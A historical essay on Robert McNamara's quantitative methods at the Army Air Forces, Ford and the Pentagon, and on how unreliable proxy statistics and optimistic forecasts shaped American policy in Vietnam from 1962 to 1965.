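# Robert McNamara's quantitative analysis in the Vietnam War and the limits of scientific method in politics

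## McNamara's methods before Vietnam: the Army Air Forces, Ford and the Pentagon

Robert McNamara (1916–2009) was the US Secretary of Defense from January 1961 to February 1968, under Presidents John F. Kennedy and Lyndon B. Johnson. He had taught accounting, compiled statistics for the Army Air Forces in the Second World War and risen through the finance side of the Ford Motor Company. At the Pentagon, he and a staff of civilian analysts changed how the United States chose weapons and planned its military budget, largely by quantifying choices that officers and politicians had previously made through experience and bargaining. He also helped direct the American war in Vietnam, where he and his commanders used numbers to judge whether they were winning. They were not winning, and historians, soldiers and former officials still disagree about how much the reliance on numbers contributed to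 the failure.

In the Vietnam War, South Vietnam's anti-communist government and its American ally fought the Viet Cong, who were communist insurgents in the South, and the regular army of communist North Vietnam. The North's government in Hanoi supplied and directed the insurgency. American presidents wanted to keep South Vietnam independent and non-communist, and they expected its fall to endanger its neighbors. The 1954 Geneva Accords, which ended French rule and divided the country, limited the American advisory group there to about seven hundred men. In November 1961 McNamara advised Kennedy to accept a proposal for a larger military commitment, assuming that the United States would never need more than six divisions on the ground in Southeast Asia. Kennedy sent thousands more advisers, though no combat units. In August 1964 Congress authorized Johnson to use force, and in March 1965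 he began the sustained bombing of the North and landed the first American ground combat troops. About half a million Americans were in the country when the communists launched the Tet Offensive, a wave of attacks on southern cities, in January 1968. McNamara left office a month later. Johnson stopped bombing the North that November, the two sides signed a peace agreement in Paris in January 1973, and the last American combat troops left in March. North Vietnam took Saigon, the southern capital, two years later.

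### Statistical control

McNamara's methods date from the spring of 1942, when he was the youngest assistant professor at Harvard Business School. The Army Air Forces had grown faster than anyone could keep track of, and their chief, General Henry "Hap" Arnold, wanted academics to teach statistical methods to young officers. McNamara went to Washington to help and eventually enlisted. He joined Charles "Tex" Thornton's Statistical Control Office, which gathered uniform figures on aircraft, bombs, airfields, fuel depots, crews and targets and used them to direct operations. According to *The Outsider*, Invention & Technology's history of McNamara's years in the car industry, he got 30 percent more flying hours out of General Curtis LeMay's B-29 bombers by establishing how many crews and planes LeMay had and scheduling them more efficiently.

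Other decisions were based on comparisons between aircraft. George Ball, who worked with McNamara as undersecretary of state, described two in his New York Review of Books review of Deborah Shapley's biography of McNamara. Thornton's analysts studied the combat records of the two main American heavy bombers, the B-17 and the B-24, and concluded that the B-17 was more effective and that the Air Forces could cut B-24 production. Later they compared two ways of reinforcing the Pacific, moving B-17s from England or deploying the newer B-29. They estimated that using the B-29 would save about 70 percent in lives, aircraft, gasoline and ground personnel.

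The 70 percent figure was an estimate, since nobody flew the campaign both ways, but clerks could count each of its components and officers could check them. According to Ball, Thornton placed his own officers throughout the organization so that headquarters would get honest data. Rescheduling the B-29s was also easier because the Air Forces owned the planes and commanded the crews, and Japan could do little to disrupt maintenance schedules. It was much harder to determine whether the extra flying hours brought Japan closer to surrender, but McNamara could improve the schedule without knowing that.

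### Ford

At the end of the war Thornton offered his team as a package to Henry Ford II, who had just taken over his family's badly run company. Ford hired all ten men. They started in 1946 and became known as the Whiz Kids, a nickname the press later gave to McNamara's young civilians at the Pentagon. The company had never had a certified audit, and an outside firm that attempted one gave up after a year. The newcomers drew up organization charts, split the company into divisions and produced its first coordinated production schedule and its first cash-flow forecast. McNamara became controller at 32. In that post he monitored the car designers' proposed spending and became known as the company's great naysayer.

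This kind of control could become obstruction. From 1949 Lewis Crusoe, the executive in charge of developing new vehicles, campaigned to rebuild Ford's cramped factories, whose cars were less reliable than Chevrolet's. McNamara responded with study after study, and the argument lasted until 1953, when Henry Ford II approved $500 million, less than half of what Crusoe had asked for. "You never want to do anything," Ford told McNamara, his controller. McNamara could also misjudge the cars his figures described. To avoid buying larger paint-drying ovens, he proposed building each car in two pieces, painting them and then welding them together. A manufacturing executive told him that welding after painting would severely weaken the structure. When McNamara persisted, the executive lost his temper, and McNamara banned him from further meetings on the subject.

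McNamara's best-known success at Ford was the Falcon, a small car. In the mid-1950s Detroit executives dismissed the Volkswagen Beetle as a car for people who could afford nothing better. McNamara asked one of his staff to find out who was buying it, and learned that the buyers were young, affluent professionals. He then commissioned forecasts of the market for foreign economy cars, which put it at 360,000 cars a year by 1961, about 6 percent of the industry's sales. He used these forecasts to wear down colleagues who held that Ford could not make money on a small car. The board approved the Falcon in March 1958. It went on sale in the autumn of 1959 at $1,912 and reached annual sales of 600,000.

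The 1956 models had gone less well. McNamara, by then head of the Ford Division, fitted them with stronger door latches and a steering wheel that gave way in a crash, offered seat belts as an option, and centered the advertising on safety. He claimed that such measures could halve injuries in car accidents. Customers at first ordered seat belts faster than Ford could supply them, but then sales of the cars stalled. Chevrolet outsold Ford by 67,000 cars in 1955 and by 190,000 in 1956. An estimate of injuries prevented could not show how customers would react to advertisements that reminded them of crashes. The industry concluded that safety does not sell and believed this for decades, although comparing two model years could not separate the effect of the advertising from other changes between them.

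McNamara opposed the Edsel, Ford's most expensive failure, from the start, though enemies later blamed him for it. He became president of the company on November 9, 1960, and 34 days later he accepted Kennedy's offer to run the Pentagon, on condition that he could do so as he saw fit and choose his own people. He expected the work to be similar in kind, and said of Ford, the Catholic Church and the Department of Defense, "Once you get a certain scale, they're all the same." Ball thought this a serious mistake. One family and its foundation controlled Ford, so a manager with their confidence could direct the whole company. The Defense Department was a loose confederation of services with their own traditions and lobbies, and it depended on Congress for its money.

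### Planning, programming and systems analysis

Enthoven and Rowen (1961), two economists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked mainly for the Air Force, examined how the department had been spending that money. *Defense Planning and Organization* compares the armed services to a college student whose father supports him. A household with a fixed income has to weigh one purchase against another, but the student gets more by asking for more, so he makes the best case he can for law books one day and a car the next. Each service likewise worked out its "requirements" and sent them up, and officials and Congress bargained them down. Hardly anyone asked whether spending the same sum differently would do more for the country's defense. Many critics wanted to fix this by merging the services. Enthoven and Rowen disagreed, because rival services had good reason to find the flaws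 in each other's plans and propose alternatives. They argued that the department lacked a sound way of choosing among them.

Alain Enthoven joined McNamara's staff in 1961, and the new Planning, Programming and Budgeting System (PPBS) followed much the same reasoning. Under PPBS, planners first set out the missions that the forces must be able to carry out. Programmers then group together everything that serves a given mission, whichever service owns it, and project its size and cost several years ahead. Finally, budget officials turn the first year of that projection into a request to Congress. Enthoven and his colleague K. Wayne Smith defended the system in their 1971 book *How Much Is Enough?* RAND's description of the book gives the system's purpose as evaluating military needs and choosing among alternative ways to meet them.

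Grouping weapons by mission mattered because it put those with the same purpose side by side. Previously, the Polaris missile submarine had competed with aircraft carriers for the Navy's money, while bombers had competed with other aircraft for the Air Force's. Polaris and the bombers both existed mainly to deter or fight a nuclear war, yet no one had to compare them. In a mid-1980s American Heritage interview, *Why the Military Can't Get the Figures Right*, Enthoven recalled that the admiral at the bargaining table was in charge of carriers and the general was in charge of bombers, and that nobody there represented the submarine.

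Enthoven's staff, the Office of Systems Analysis, used systems analysis to compare options for McNamara. From 1965 Enthoven ran the office with the rank of assistant secretary. A reviewer for Time, in *Too Little McNamara?*, counted it among McNamara's "showpiece creations". RAND's textbook *Systems Analysis and Policy Planning*, edited by Quade and Boucher (1968), divides the work into four steps. The analyst states the goal (formulation), lists ways of reaching it (search), estimates what each would cost and achieve (evaluation), and asks what the comparison means for the decision, including the point at which further spending stops being worthwhile (interpretation).

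The mathematics was mostly simple. *Solving defense problems with Sophomore economics*, a post on the defense procurement blog Acquisition Talk, quotes Enthoven and the political scientist Clark Murdock on the difference between systems analysis and operations research. In operations research, the objective and the conditions are given, and the analyst calculates the best solution. A systems analyst puts more effort into seeing how the answer changes when the objective or the assumptions change. The main tool is marginal comparison, which looks at what the next dollar buys rather than what the average dollar has bought. Enthoven joked that economists learn this as sophomores and believe it only after they have a doctorate. The blogger finds this confidence in marginal analysis naive, and points out that firms that tried to set prices by marginal cost in the early twentieth century priced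 their goods badly and went back to average cost.

The dispute over the B-70 bomber went through all these steps. LeMay and other Air Force leaders wanted a new bomber that flew higher, faster and farther than the last, as each earlier bomber had. Enthoven and his colleagues began with the goal, which they defined, drawing on RAND's earlier studies, as surviving a Soviet attack and being able to strike back. The B-70 met that goal poorly, because bombers sat on a few airfields that missiles could destroy. A Polaris submarine at sea was safe from surprise attack, and the Soviet Union would have to use several missiles to destroy one American Minuteman in its concrete silo. The B-70 was also far more expensive than ballistic missiles, and the analysts put its cost well above the Air Force's figure. The Air Force answered that a commander could launch bombers on warning and call them back. Enthoven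 replied that bombers needed to launch on warning only because they were so vulnerable on the ground. The department cancelled the B-70 and sped up Polaris and Minuteman.

Enthoven's office treated the future size of the Soviet force as uncertain. McNamara approved an extra Minuteman factory, which he expected never to use, in case the Soviet build-up was larger than the intelligence agencies predicted. The factory would save time if more missiles were needed, and it cost much less than building them in advance.

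### How many warheads are enough

The choice of the submarine did not settle how many warheads the United States needed. McNamara based his answer on a goal he called assured destruction, which meant being able, even after a Soviet first strike, to do so much damage in return that no Soviet leader would order one. In a memorandum to Kennedy in November 1962, he admitted that nobody could say precisely how much damage that was. He thought it "reasonable to assume" that killing 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroying more than two-thirds of its industry would be enough. The goal later became 20 to 25 percent of the population and half of industry. An *Editorial Note* from the State Department's Office of the Historian quotes Enthoven and Smith, who described this standard as a "judgment" that McNamara reached and that the President and Congress accepted.

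Enthoven and Smith's table lists the estimated damage from different numbers of one-megaton warheads reaching their targets. One hundred would kill about 37 million people, 15 percent of the Soviet population, and destroy 59 percent of industrial capacity, which exceeds the goal for industry but falls short of the goal for population. Two hundred would kill 21 percent of the population, just over the goal's lower limit of 20 percent, and destroy 72 percent of industrial capacity. The second hundred therefore add much less damage than the first, with deaths rising by 6 percentage points and industrial damage by 13.

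McNamara presented a similar calculation that runs up to 1,600 warheads. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that also studies nuclear weapons, reprinted it in *The U.S. Nuclear War Plan*. The figures differ a little from Enthoven and Smith's, but the curve has the same shape. The last two columns of the table below divide each increase by the number of warheads needed to produce it.

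| Warheads delivered | Population killed | Industry destroyed | Added deaths per extra 100 warheads | Added industrial damage per extra 100 warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 11% | 50% | 11 points | 50 points |
| 200 | 19% | 65% | 8 points | 15 points |
| 400 | 28% | 74% | 4.5 points | 4.5 points |
| 800 | 39% | 77% | 2.75 points | 0.75 points |
| 1,200 | 45% | 79% | 1.5 points | 0.5 points |
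| 1,600 | 49% | 80% | 1 point | 0.25 points |

The decline occurs because planners aim the first warheads at the largest cities, so each later one has to go to a smaller place. Beyond about 850 warheads, McNamara explained, the targets would be towns of fewer than 20,000 people. Enthoven called this the "flat-of-the-curve" argument. On a graph of targets destroyed against dollars spent, the line rises steeply and then levels off once "you've shot at everything that's worth shooting at."

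Larger bombs do not solve the problem, because the radius of a bomb's blast grows with the cube root of its yield, and the area it destroys therefore grows with the yield raised to the power of two-thirds. A one-megaton weapon has ten times the yield of a 100-kiloton weapon but destroys only about 4.6 times the area, since 10^(2/3) ≈ 4.6. Analysts therefore measured arsenals in "equivalent megatons", which adjust for this effect, so that they could compare many different mixtures of weapons on one scale.

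Choosing a number of warheads from the table still required judgment. By McNamara's figures, 200 warheads fall just short of the 1962 goal on both counts, and 400 exceed it. For the later goal, 200 are very nearly enough, so changing the goal, which was admittedly a judgment, could halve the number required. The curve also flattens sooner for industry than for people. Going from 400 warheads to 800 adds only 3 points of industrial damage but raises the death toll by about ten points, or 26 million people. McNamara ran the calculation again on the assumption that the Soviet Union built fallout shelters across the country, in which case 400 warheads would kill 21 percent of the population instead of 28. Enthoven had this kind of exploration in mind when he said that his analysts were not looking for a single best solution.

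Sometimes the analysis led McNamara to give up a goal. In a draft memorandum to President Johnson, he set out three options for the country's strategic forces. One aimed to keep American deaths very low even in the heaviest possible Soviet attack, no matter what the Soviet Union built in response. He rejected it as very expensive and probably infeasible.

### Proxy measures

Choosing a nuclear force suited this method unusually well. The inputs were physical things with known prices, and the goal stayed the same from one calculation to the next once McNamara had set it. Physicists knew from tests how blast varied with yield and distance, and cities were fixed targets. The Soviet Union could respond with shelters, missile defenses or more weapons, but analysts could count and price these too, and they took years to build.

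Even here, the table did not show what McNamara most wanted to know, whether Soviet leaders would be deterred. That depended on what they thought, which no one could observe directly. He counted the people and factories he could destroy and assumed that enough destruction would deter. Such a count is a proxy measure, a countable quantity used in place of the thing one wants to know. The B-29's flying hours were a proxy for pressure on Japan. RAND's analysts knew the difficulty well, and one heading in the volume that Quade and Boucher edited describes measures of effectiveness as "inevitably approximate".

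A proxy can mislead for years if it is poorly connected to what it is meant to measure. Western governments believed that the Soviet Union and its allies hopelessly outnumbered them on the ground in Europe, because their officers compared the two sides by counting divisions. When Enthoven's staff counted men, tanks and guns instead, they found the two sides roughly equal. Enthoven told American Heritage that governments saw little point in strengthening their conventional forces when they thought the position hopeless. His staff could correct the error because they could count the soldiers and equipment that made up a division.

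In South Vietnam the Americans wanted the rural population to support the Saigon government, and the Viet Cong and Hanoi to give up. Analysts could not count popular support or the enemy's will to fight. The Office of Systems Analysis did not run the reporting in the war's first years, and Enthoven and Smith later argued that the war had suffered from too little systems analysis. McNamara's figures came from American advisers and South Vietnamese officials, who reported what they could count, such as weapons captured, enemy attacks and fortified villages completed.

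## The progress statistics of 1962 and 1963 and the planned withdrawal

In 1962 and 1963 the United States was still trying to defeat the Viet Cong with South Vietnamese soldiers. It gave President Ngo Dinh Diem's government money, weapons, helicopter support and thousands of advisers. The advisers served under a new headquarters in Saigon, Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), led by General Paul Harkins. McNamara took charge of the policy in the spring of 1962. By July he had held six conferences with his commanders, and he wanted them to show progress in figures.

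### What MACV counted

MACV's reports covered the government's military operations, Viet Cong attacks and smaller armed incidents, the killed and captured on each side, weapons lost and captured, and strategic hamlets completed. A strategic hamlet was a fenced rural settlement with its own militia, meant to separate the villagers from the Viet Cong and give them security and a chance of a better living. Diem's brother Ngo Dinh Nhu drove the hamlet program, which was the center of pacification, the effort to bring the rural population under the government's protection and control. In August 1962 the government announced that it had completed more than 2,500 hamlets. According to *Part IV B 2* of the Pentagon Papers, the Defense Department's secret history of the war, construction that spring and summer had followed no coordinated pattern, and the Americans had little or no influence over it.

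All of these were proxy measures, and several could improve even when the war was not going better. Viet Cong attacks could fall because the insurgents had pulled back to replace their dead and receive new weapons, and government operations could rise because officers were marching troops through empty countryside. John Newman, a historian who believes that MACV misled McNamara on purpose, writes in *1962 OB Deception II* that for one of the 1962 conferences MACV reported Viet Cong activity only from the lulls, although the insurgents had carried out more than 200 minor offensives and over 3,000 armed incidents since late March. He also holds that most of the government operations set against this activity were fictitious. Reporting only the lulls would have misled McNamara even if no one intended it, and intent is the harder part of Newman's case to prove.

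McNamara drew confident conclusions from such reports. In May 1962 he told the reporter Neil Sheehan, "Every quantitative measure we have shows we're winning this war." The remark appears in *1962-1963*, an episode of Harold Ford's CIA history of the agency's dealings with Vietnam policymakers. *Secretary McNamara Encouraged by Developments in Vietnam* records that at a news conference in early July he cited an improved "ratio of killed and captured" but cautioned that final victory was years away. Later that month he said that military aid was "paying off" and, according to *Secretary McNamara in Meetings on Vietnam*, praised the strategic hamlets for teaching villagers to elect their leaders by secret ballot.

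Early in 1962, Edward Lansdale, an Air Force brigadier general who had advised Diem in the 1950s, reportedly told McNamara that his list of measures lacked an "x-factor". McNamara penciled it in and asked what it was. Lansdale said it was the feelings of the ordinary rural Vietnamese. McNamara erased the entry and remarked sarcastically that he could not measure it. The story comes from *Why Vietnam Matters*, a 2008 memoir by Lansdale's former subordinate Rufus Phillips, and details such as the pencil and the sarcasm may have changed in retelling over forty-six years. But the objection itself dates from the period, since Phillips put a version of it in writing in May 1963, when he was in charge of rural affairs at the American aid mission in Saigon.

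### How the figures reached Washington

The hamlet count began with the province chiefs, who governed the countryside for Diem and stood to gain from a high count. Phillips (1963), in *Vietnam Journal*, wrote that the central government rewarded some chiefs and punished others for their progress in establishing hamlets, and that it looked almost entirely at quantity. Officials struggled, he wrote, to grasp that a strategic hamlet "is a state of mind". Phillips had accompanied the interior minister to hamlets where the minister praised the province chief for moving the population at no expense to the government. He later learned that the chief had needed two companies of the Civil Guard, a local security force, to keep the people from leaving.

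Phillips judged a hamlet by whether its inhabitants had the will and the means to resist the Viet Cong. By that test, far fewer hamlets were viable than the government listed as complete. He estimated that in Long An, a province just south of Saigon where he thought the leadership was good, 30 percent of the hamlets deserved to be called complete. Another 30 percent provided a minimum of security, and the remaining 40 percent were hamlets in name only. He considered the apparent progress "largely illusory" in most of the Mekong Delta, the populous rice-growing region of the far south. But he also wrote that the program had proved itself wherever officials carried it out well.

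A province chief who reported honestly would therefore have looked worse than a neighbor who fenced in unwilling villagers and counted them. Diem's government depended on American aid, so it also had an interest in showing that the aid was working. Harkins's officers might have corrected the figures, but their task was to train the South Vietnamese army. According to the CIA history, they played down its failings for fear that Washington would think they were training it badly. Superiors overrode negative reports and urged dissenting junior officers to "get on the team". By May 1963 McNamara had ordered MACV to send Washington only finished intelligence reports. Several intelligence officers at the Pentagon complained that MACV's estimates were becoming "unassailable" because nobody in Washington could see the facts behind them.

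Officials in Washington also revised a gloomy judgment of their own. In February 1963 the intelligence agencies drafted a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for the President, which found "very great weaknesses" in South Vietnam's leadership, morale and intelligence. John McCone, the Director of Central Intelligence, rebuked the drafters for disagreeing so sharply with "the people who know Vietnam best", most of them senior policy advisers, and told them to consult those people and revise the draft. The final version, in April, said that Communist progress "has been blunted". McCone himself had told McNamara in June 1962 that he doubted the American effort would succeed in the long run.

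Some of the good news was true, since American helicopters and better weapons did help the South Vietnamese army in 1962. But in January 1963 the army failed to destroy a far smaller Viet Cong force at the village of Ap Bac and lost five American helicopters. Reporters in Saigon, who talked to the junior advisers, described the war more accurately than the ambassadors and commanders did.

### The 1965 deadline

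At the Honolulu conference of July 1962, McNamara asked General Harkins how long it would take to eliminate the Viet Cong as a significant force. Harkins estimated about a year from the time when the South Vietnamese forces became fully operational and began to press the enemy in all areas, but nobody could say when that would be. McNamara wanted a conservative figure, so he assumed three years, which meant the end of 1965. In the Pentagon Papers' *Phased Withdrawal of U.S. Forces in Vietnam, 1962-64*, the Defense Department's historians compared this deadline with the campaigns in Malaya and the Philippines, where governments had each needed the better part of a dozen years to defeat guerrillas in more favorable circumstances. The historians called the predictions behind the American plan "Micawberesque", after the Dickens character who is always sure that something will turn up.

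McNamara then had his commanders plan an American departure. MACV's first version, of January 1963, would have reduced the American force from 12,200 in fiscal year 1965 to 5,900 the next year and 1,500 by 1968. Military aid for fiscal years 1965 through 1968 would total $673 million. McNamara found this too slow and too expensive, and objected that the plan would train more Vietnamese troops than the country could support and give them overly sophisticated weapons. He wanted aid to fall to no more than $50 million a year once the insurgency was under control. The revised plan cost $399 million, although it covered an additional year. American aid would shrink while the South Vietnamese took over the fighting, a combination that the department's historians thought unrealistic.

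In the autumn of 1963 McNamara and General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, went to Vietnam to see whether the deadline still held. Diem had spent the summer suppressing Buddhist protests, and their report called the political situation "deeply serious", but they saw little danger that it would affect the war. As Newman writes in *NSAM 263*, they recommended completing the military campaign in the northern and central parts of the country by the end of 1964 and in the Mekong Delta a year later. William Sullivan, a State Department official on the trip, called the withdrawal pledge "totally unrealistic", according to the Miller Center's *Presidential Oral History*. The White House nevertheless announced on October 2, in a statement reproduced by the American Presidency Project, that the two men thought American forces could finish most of their work in Vietnam before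 1966 and that 1,000 Americans could leave by the end of 1963.

By then the statistics had begun to worsen. Analysts at the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research examined the trends since July and found a steady decline of more than three months. Their memorandum met "a storm of disagreement", according to the Pentagon Papers, and the administration disregarded it. Even inflated figures could show a decline over time, because officials who exaggerate by a similar amount each month still report worse figures when conditions worsen. McNamara and Taylor were more impressed by the overall level of progress than by the trend.

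### What McNamara learned in December 1963

On November 1, 1963, South Vietnamese generals overthrew Diem with American acquiescence, and he and his brother were murdered the next day. Kennedy was assassinated three weeks later. When McNamara returned to Saigon on December 19, Diem's officials no longer controlled the reports. Military and civilian advisers from six critical provinces around the capital and in the delta briefed him in person. Sullivan wrote in *Memorandum for the Record* that their accounts were "uniformly discouraging" and indicated "a considerable falsification of data by the previous Vietnamese ...".

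Henry Cabot Lodge, the American ambassador, also handed McNamara an unsigned account of conditions in Long An. Lodge had noted on his copy that the writer was "an intelligent American" who "doesn't want to sign his name". The account appears in the official Foreign Relations series as the State Department's *Report on the Situation in Long An Province*, and it compares the reported figures with what the visitor found.

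| Long An province | Previously reported | Found in December 1963 |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic hamlets | 219 complete | No more than 35 serving their purpose |
| Armed militia squads | 147 | No more than 50, in 37 hamlets |

Nine of the 35 working hamlets were really parts of the provincial capital or of district towns, which leaves 26 in the countryside, about 12 percent of the reported total. The Viet Cong had badly damaged 167 hamlets, and only five of those still had any armed militia. At Hoa Phu, a few kilometers from the provincial capital, three or four of about 130 families remained. A few Viet Cong had reportedly "asked" the residents to pull down their houses and cut the fence. A government platoon was stationed within pistol shot, behind a moat and barbed wire, and had apparently stayed there.

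False reporting accounts for only part of the gap. Phillips had judged 30 percent of Long An's hamlets complete in May, and the December figure was 35 out of 219, or 16 percent. The two men may have applied different standards, but the hamlets were clearly damaged, and McNamara believed that the Viet Cong had made great progress since the coup. The official count included hamlets that had never worked. It also missed the loss of hamlets that had worked, because it recorded a hamlet when officials declared it complete and did not show whether it survived.

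McNamara called the situation "very disturbing" in a December 21 memorandum to President Johnson, which Baumann reprints in *Excerpt from the Pentagon Papers (1963–1964)*. He warned that unless present trends were reversed within two or three months, South Vietnam would become neutral at best and more likely communist. His best guess was that conditions in the countryside had been deteriorating since July, and that the Americans had not realized how much "because of our undue dependence on distorted Vietnamese reporting". McCone wrote the same day that the statistics they had used to gauge the war were "grossly in error".

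Both men put the fault mainly on the Vietnamese. The new rulers in Saigon gladly agreed, since the failures they exposed were all Diem's, and at their briefing they explained frankly why the old regime had let things get so bad. But Phillips, an American official, had described the inflated hamlet count seven months earlier, and American officers had filtered their own subordinates' reports. At every level, people supplied the evidence used to judge their own performance. McNamara had nothing in South Vietnam's provinces like Thornton's wartime network of statistical officers. He now asked for enough additional American staff to give Washington "a reliable, independent U.S. appraisal". When the Americans began scoring hamlets systematically in 1967, their own advisers did the grading.

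McNamara kept asking for statistics. In 1964, according to David Halberstam's *The Best and the Brightest* (1972), Desmond FitzGerald of the CIA was briefing him on Vietnam every week and growing uneasy at his requests for more numbers. FitzGerald finally told him that most of the statistics were meaningless and that the war would be much harder than they thought. McNamara nodded curtly and never asked him for another briefing. Halberstam had covered the war for the New York Times and wrote within a decade of the event, but he did not identify his source, and FitzGerald had died in 1967.

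The Lansdale and FitzGerald stories are often used to illustrate what the pollster Daniel Yankelovich named the McNamara fallacy, treating whatever is hard to measure as unimportant. The documents of 1963 are better evidence, and they show a more basic problem, false reporting of things that were easy to count. Two-thirds of the militia squads reported in Long An, for example, did not exist. Reports on the peasants' feelings would have helped little if they had come from the same province chiefs.

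### Budgets and politics

The withdrawal plan may have depended less on these figures than its public defense suggested. In *I Made Mistakes*, a study of McNamara's Vietnam policy, Basha i Novosejt (2019) presents the plan as largely a matter of budgets and bureaucracy, with McNamara as its main architect. He saw his job as holding down the cost of the war and the pressure to enlarge it. She writes that in the months before October 1963 he could ignore or suppress negative reports from the field. Her chapter *The Fall of 1963* adds that, of the advisers who first proposed the 1965 date, only Harkins seemed to believe there would be peace by then.

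The White House recordings of October 2 support her. McNamara gave Kennedy two reasons for announcing the date. He expected the military campaign to be complete by the end of 1965, and if it was not, he thought the Americans could still bring most of their men home after training the Vietnamese to take over. When McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, asked what the point was, McNamara replied, "We need a way to get out of Vietnam." Kennedy had asked whether the plan assumed that the war was going well, and whether it could make the administration look foolish if the war went badly. But he also said that if 1965 did not work out they would choose another year, in the exchange that gives the Miller Center's *We'll Get a New Date* (2025) its title.

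The department's historians listed further motives for the planned withdrawal in the Pentagon Papers. Berlin and Cuba mattered more to Washington than Vietnam did, and a timetable for leaving helped McNamara resist requests for more men. The State Department also hoped that uncertainty about American support would frighten Diem into reform. But the historians concluded that officials apparently believed the optimistic reports. Noam Chomsky argues on ZNetwork that withdrawal was always conditional on victory and that Kennedy gave instructions that October to intensify the war. Kennedy had said in July that leaving would mean the collapse of Southeast Asia as well as South Vietnam. On Chomsky's reading, the plan depended on good figures because withdrawal required victory.

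Events after December offer a rough test of these accounts. If the budget had been the only motive, bad news from the provinces should have made little difference, and at first that was the case. McNamara's gloomy memorandum to Johnson still advised that American resources and personnel "cannot usefully be substantially increased". The first 1,000 men left on schedule that month, although the historians called this "essentially an accounting exercise". By early March 1964, McNamara and his commanders agreed that the insurgency would last beyond 1965, and on March 27 Washington stopped work on the withdrawal plan. The figures may explain that decision, but the presidency had changed hands in the same weeks that they collapsed, and Basha i Novosejt thinks Johnson's economic and political preferences did more to end the plan than events in South Vietnam. It seems most likely that McNamara wanted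 to limit the commitment anyway and that the statistics let him present withdrawal as a result of success. When they no longer supported that argument, he had no agreed case for leaving a war that the United States was losing. By December 1964 the United States had 23,000 troops in South Vietnam and was sending more.

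## The forecasts behind the troop increases of 1965 to 1967

In the spring of 1965 the South Vietnamese army was still losing, despite the American bombing of the North and the arrival of the first American combat troops. On June 7 General William Westmoreland, who had succeeded Harkins at MACV the year before, cabled that North Vietnamese regulars had entered the country and that more might be on the way. He asked for 41,000 more combat troops at once and another 52,000 later, according to University of Virginia Press' *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 10 June 1965*. McNamara's memoir *In Retrospect*, written with VanDeMark, calls the cable a "bombshell". Less than two years earlier McNamara had planned to have most of the Americans home by the end of 1965, and now he had to advise Johnson on whether to send the troops Westmoreland had requested.

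### Forty-four battalions

Westmoreland, the commander in the field, requested 44 combat battalions of several hundred men each: 34 American, nine South Korean and one from Australia and New Zealand. McNamara passed the figure on with only a light check. In a telephone call that Coleman, Selverstone and Matthews transcribe in *Lyndon Johnson and Robert McNamara on 2 July 1965*, he told Johnson that Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, would point out that commanders always ask for more than they need. McNamara agreed, but he thought 44 battalions "comes pretty close to the minimum requirement" in this case.

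In the same call, Johnson asked whether the United States would have any assurance of winning if it did everything it could, or whether a handful of Viet Cong could keep the war going indefinitely. McNamara passed the question to General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who set up a small study group. John McNaughton, the assistant secretary of defense who handled much of McNamara's Vietnam work, sent the group his suggestions. He defined winning as showing the Viet Cong that they could not win, as a step toward a settlement that left Saigon in control of most of the country. He wanted the assurance to be better than 75 percent, "whatever that means". He also asked the group to show how much weaker its conclusions would be if the key assumptions were wrong, as Enthoven's analysts routinely did.

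The group reported on July 14 that it saw no reason why the United States could not win if it had the will and showed it in its strategy and operations. *U.S. Ground Strategy and Force Deployments* (2011), a volume of the Pentagon Papers, includes the group's calculations of how many battalions might be needed beyond the first 44. The group assumed that the enemy could attack in all four of South Vietnam's military zones at once, with up to four battalions at one place in each zone and a single battalion at another. It also assumed that a superiority of four to one would give a high probability of victory. Each zone would therefore need twenty battalions to defend against five, plus troops to guard the bases. The group concluded that the allies would need 35 more battalions if Americans fought in all four zones, but only 7 more if they stayed north of Saigon.

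The answer depended heavily on how many troops the enemy could add. At four to one, one more attacking battalion in each zone would require sixteen more on the other side, over a third of the 44-battalion force. The Defense Department's historians wrote that the group had done very little analysis of enemy recruitment and infiltration. McNaughton had warned that an American build-up could draw in more North Vietnamese regulars.

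No one has found a calculation behind the further 100,000 men whom McNamara expected to send in 1966. Westmoreland put them at 27 battalions. The historians could find no document explaining that number and thought it simplest to assume that he got roughly what he asked for. They also found that McNamara was already considering a 63-battalion expansion of the armed forces on July 12, four days before he reached Saigon to ask Westmoreland what he needed. That figure is close to the 61 battalions made up of the first 34 American battalions and the further 27. On July 17, while McNamara was still in Saigon, his deputy cabled him that Johnson had approved the first 34, so McNamara's memorandum three days later argued for a decision that Johnson had largely made already.

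### The memorandum of July 20, 1965

In 1965, McNamara recommended raising American strength from about 70,000 to about 175,000 men. He added that perhaps 100,000 more might be necessary early in 1966, and that later deployments would depend on developments. Under his plan, American and allied troops would seek out and destroy the enemy's regular battalions, after which the South Vietnamese would resume pacification. Vassar College's *Summary of Secretary of Defense Robert S. McNamara’s Memo to President Johnson* contains the memo's main passages.

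A common rule of thumb was that a government needs ten soldiers for every guerrilla. McNamara admitted that, by this rule, his force was too small to make much difference. He argued that the rule was becoming less relevant because the Viet Cong were moving to a "Third Stage" of conventional war, in which their larger units would be easier to find and attack. In a draft from the beginning of July, *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965* (McNamara, 1965), he had also counted the 44 foreign battalions as equal to 100 South Vietnamese ones. South Vietnam had 141 battalions of its own, so by that count the reinforcement would increase the government side's strength by about 70 percent. McNaughton also suspected that the ten-to-one rule might no longer apply, but he told the study group that he had "no reason to be sure".

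McNamara acknowledged in the draft that Hanoi might send large numbers of men south if the war began to turn against it, and that the Viet Cong might find ways to keep fighting at their present intensity almost indefinitely. He expected a long war that might test American endurance as much as Vietnamese. He included a CIA estimate that Hanoi would probably change its strategy only if it saw no prospect of early victory, had no hope of outlasting the Americans, and was suffering increasing damage in the North from bombing. On July 20 he added that success against the big units might "drive the VC back into the trees", where American troops and aircraft would be of limited use, but he thought the South Vietnamese could then cope if the Americans helped them.

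McNamara's other predictions were more comforting. He thought that American deaths might reach about 500 a month by the end of the year, that the risk of war with China or the Soviet Union would remain small, and that the American public would support the plan because it was "sensible and courageous" and likely to succeed. Westmoreland gave him a timetable in which the United States would stop losing by the end of 1965, take the offensive in the first half of 1966, and destroy the remaining enemy forces over the following year to eighteen months, ending the war by the end of 1967. The timetable depended on Westmoreland's assumption that the Viet Cong would refuse to endure further losses once they were convinced they could not win.

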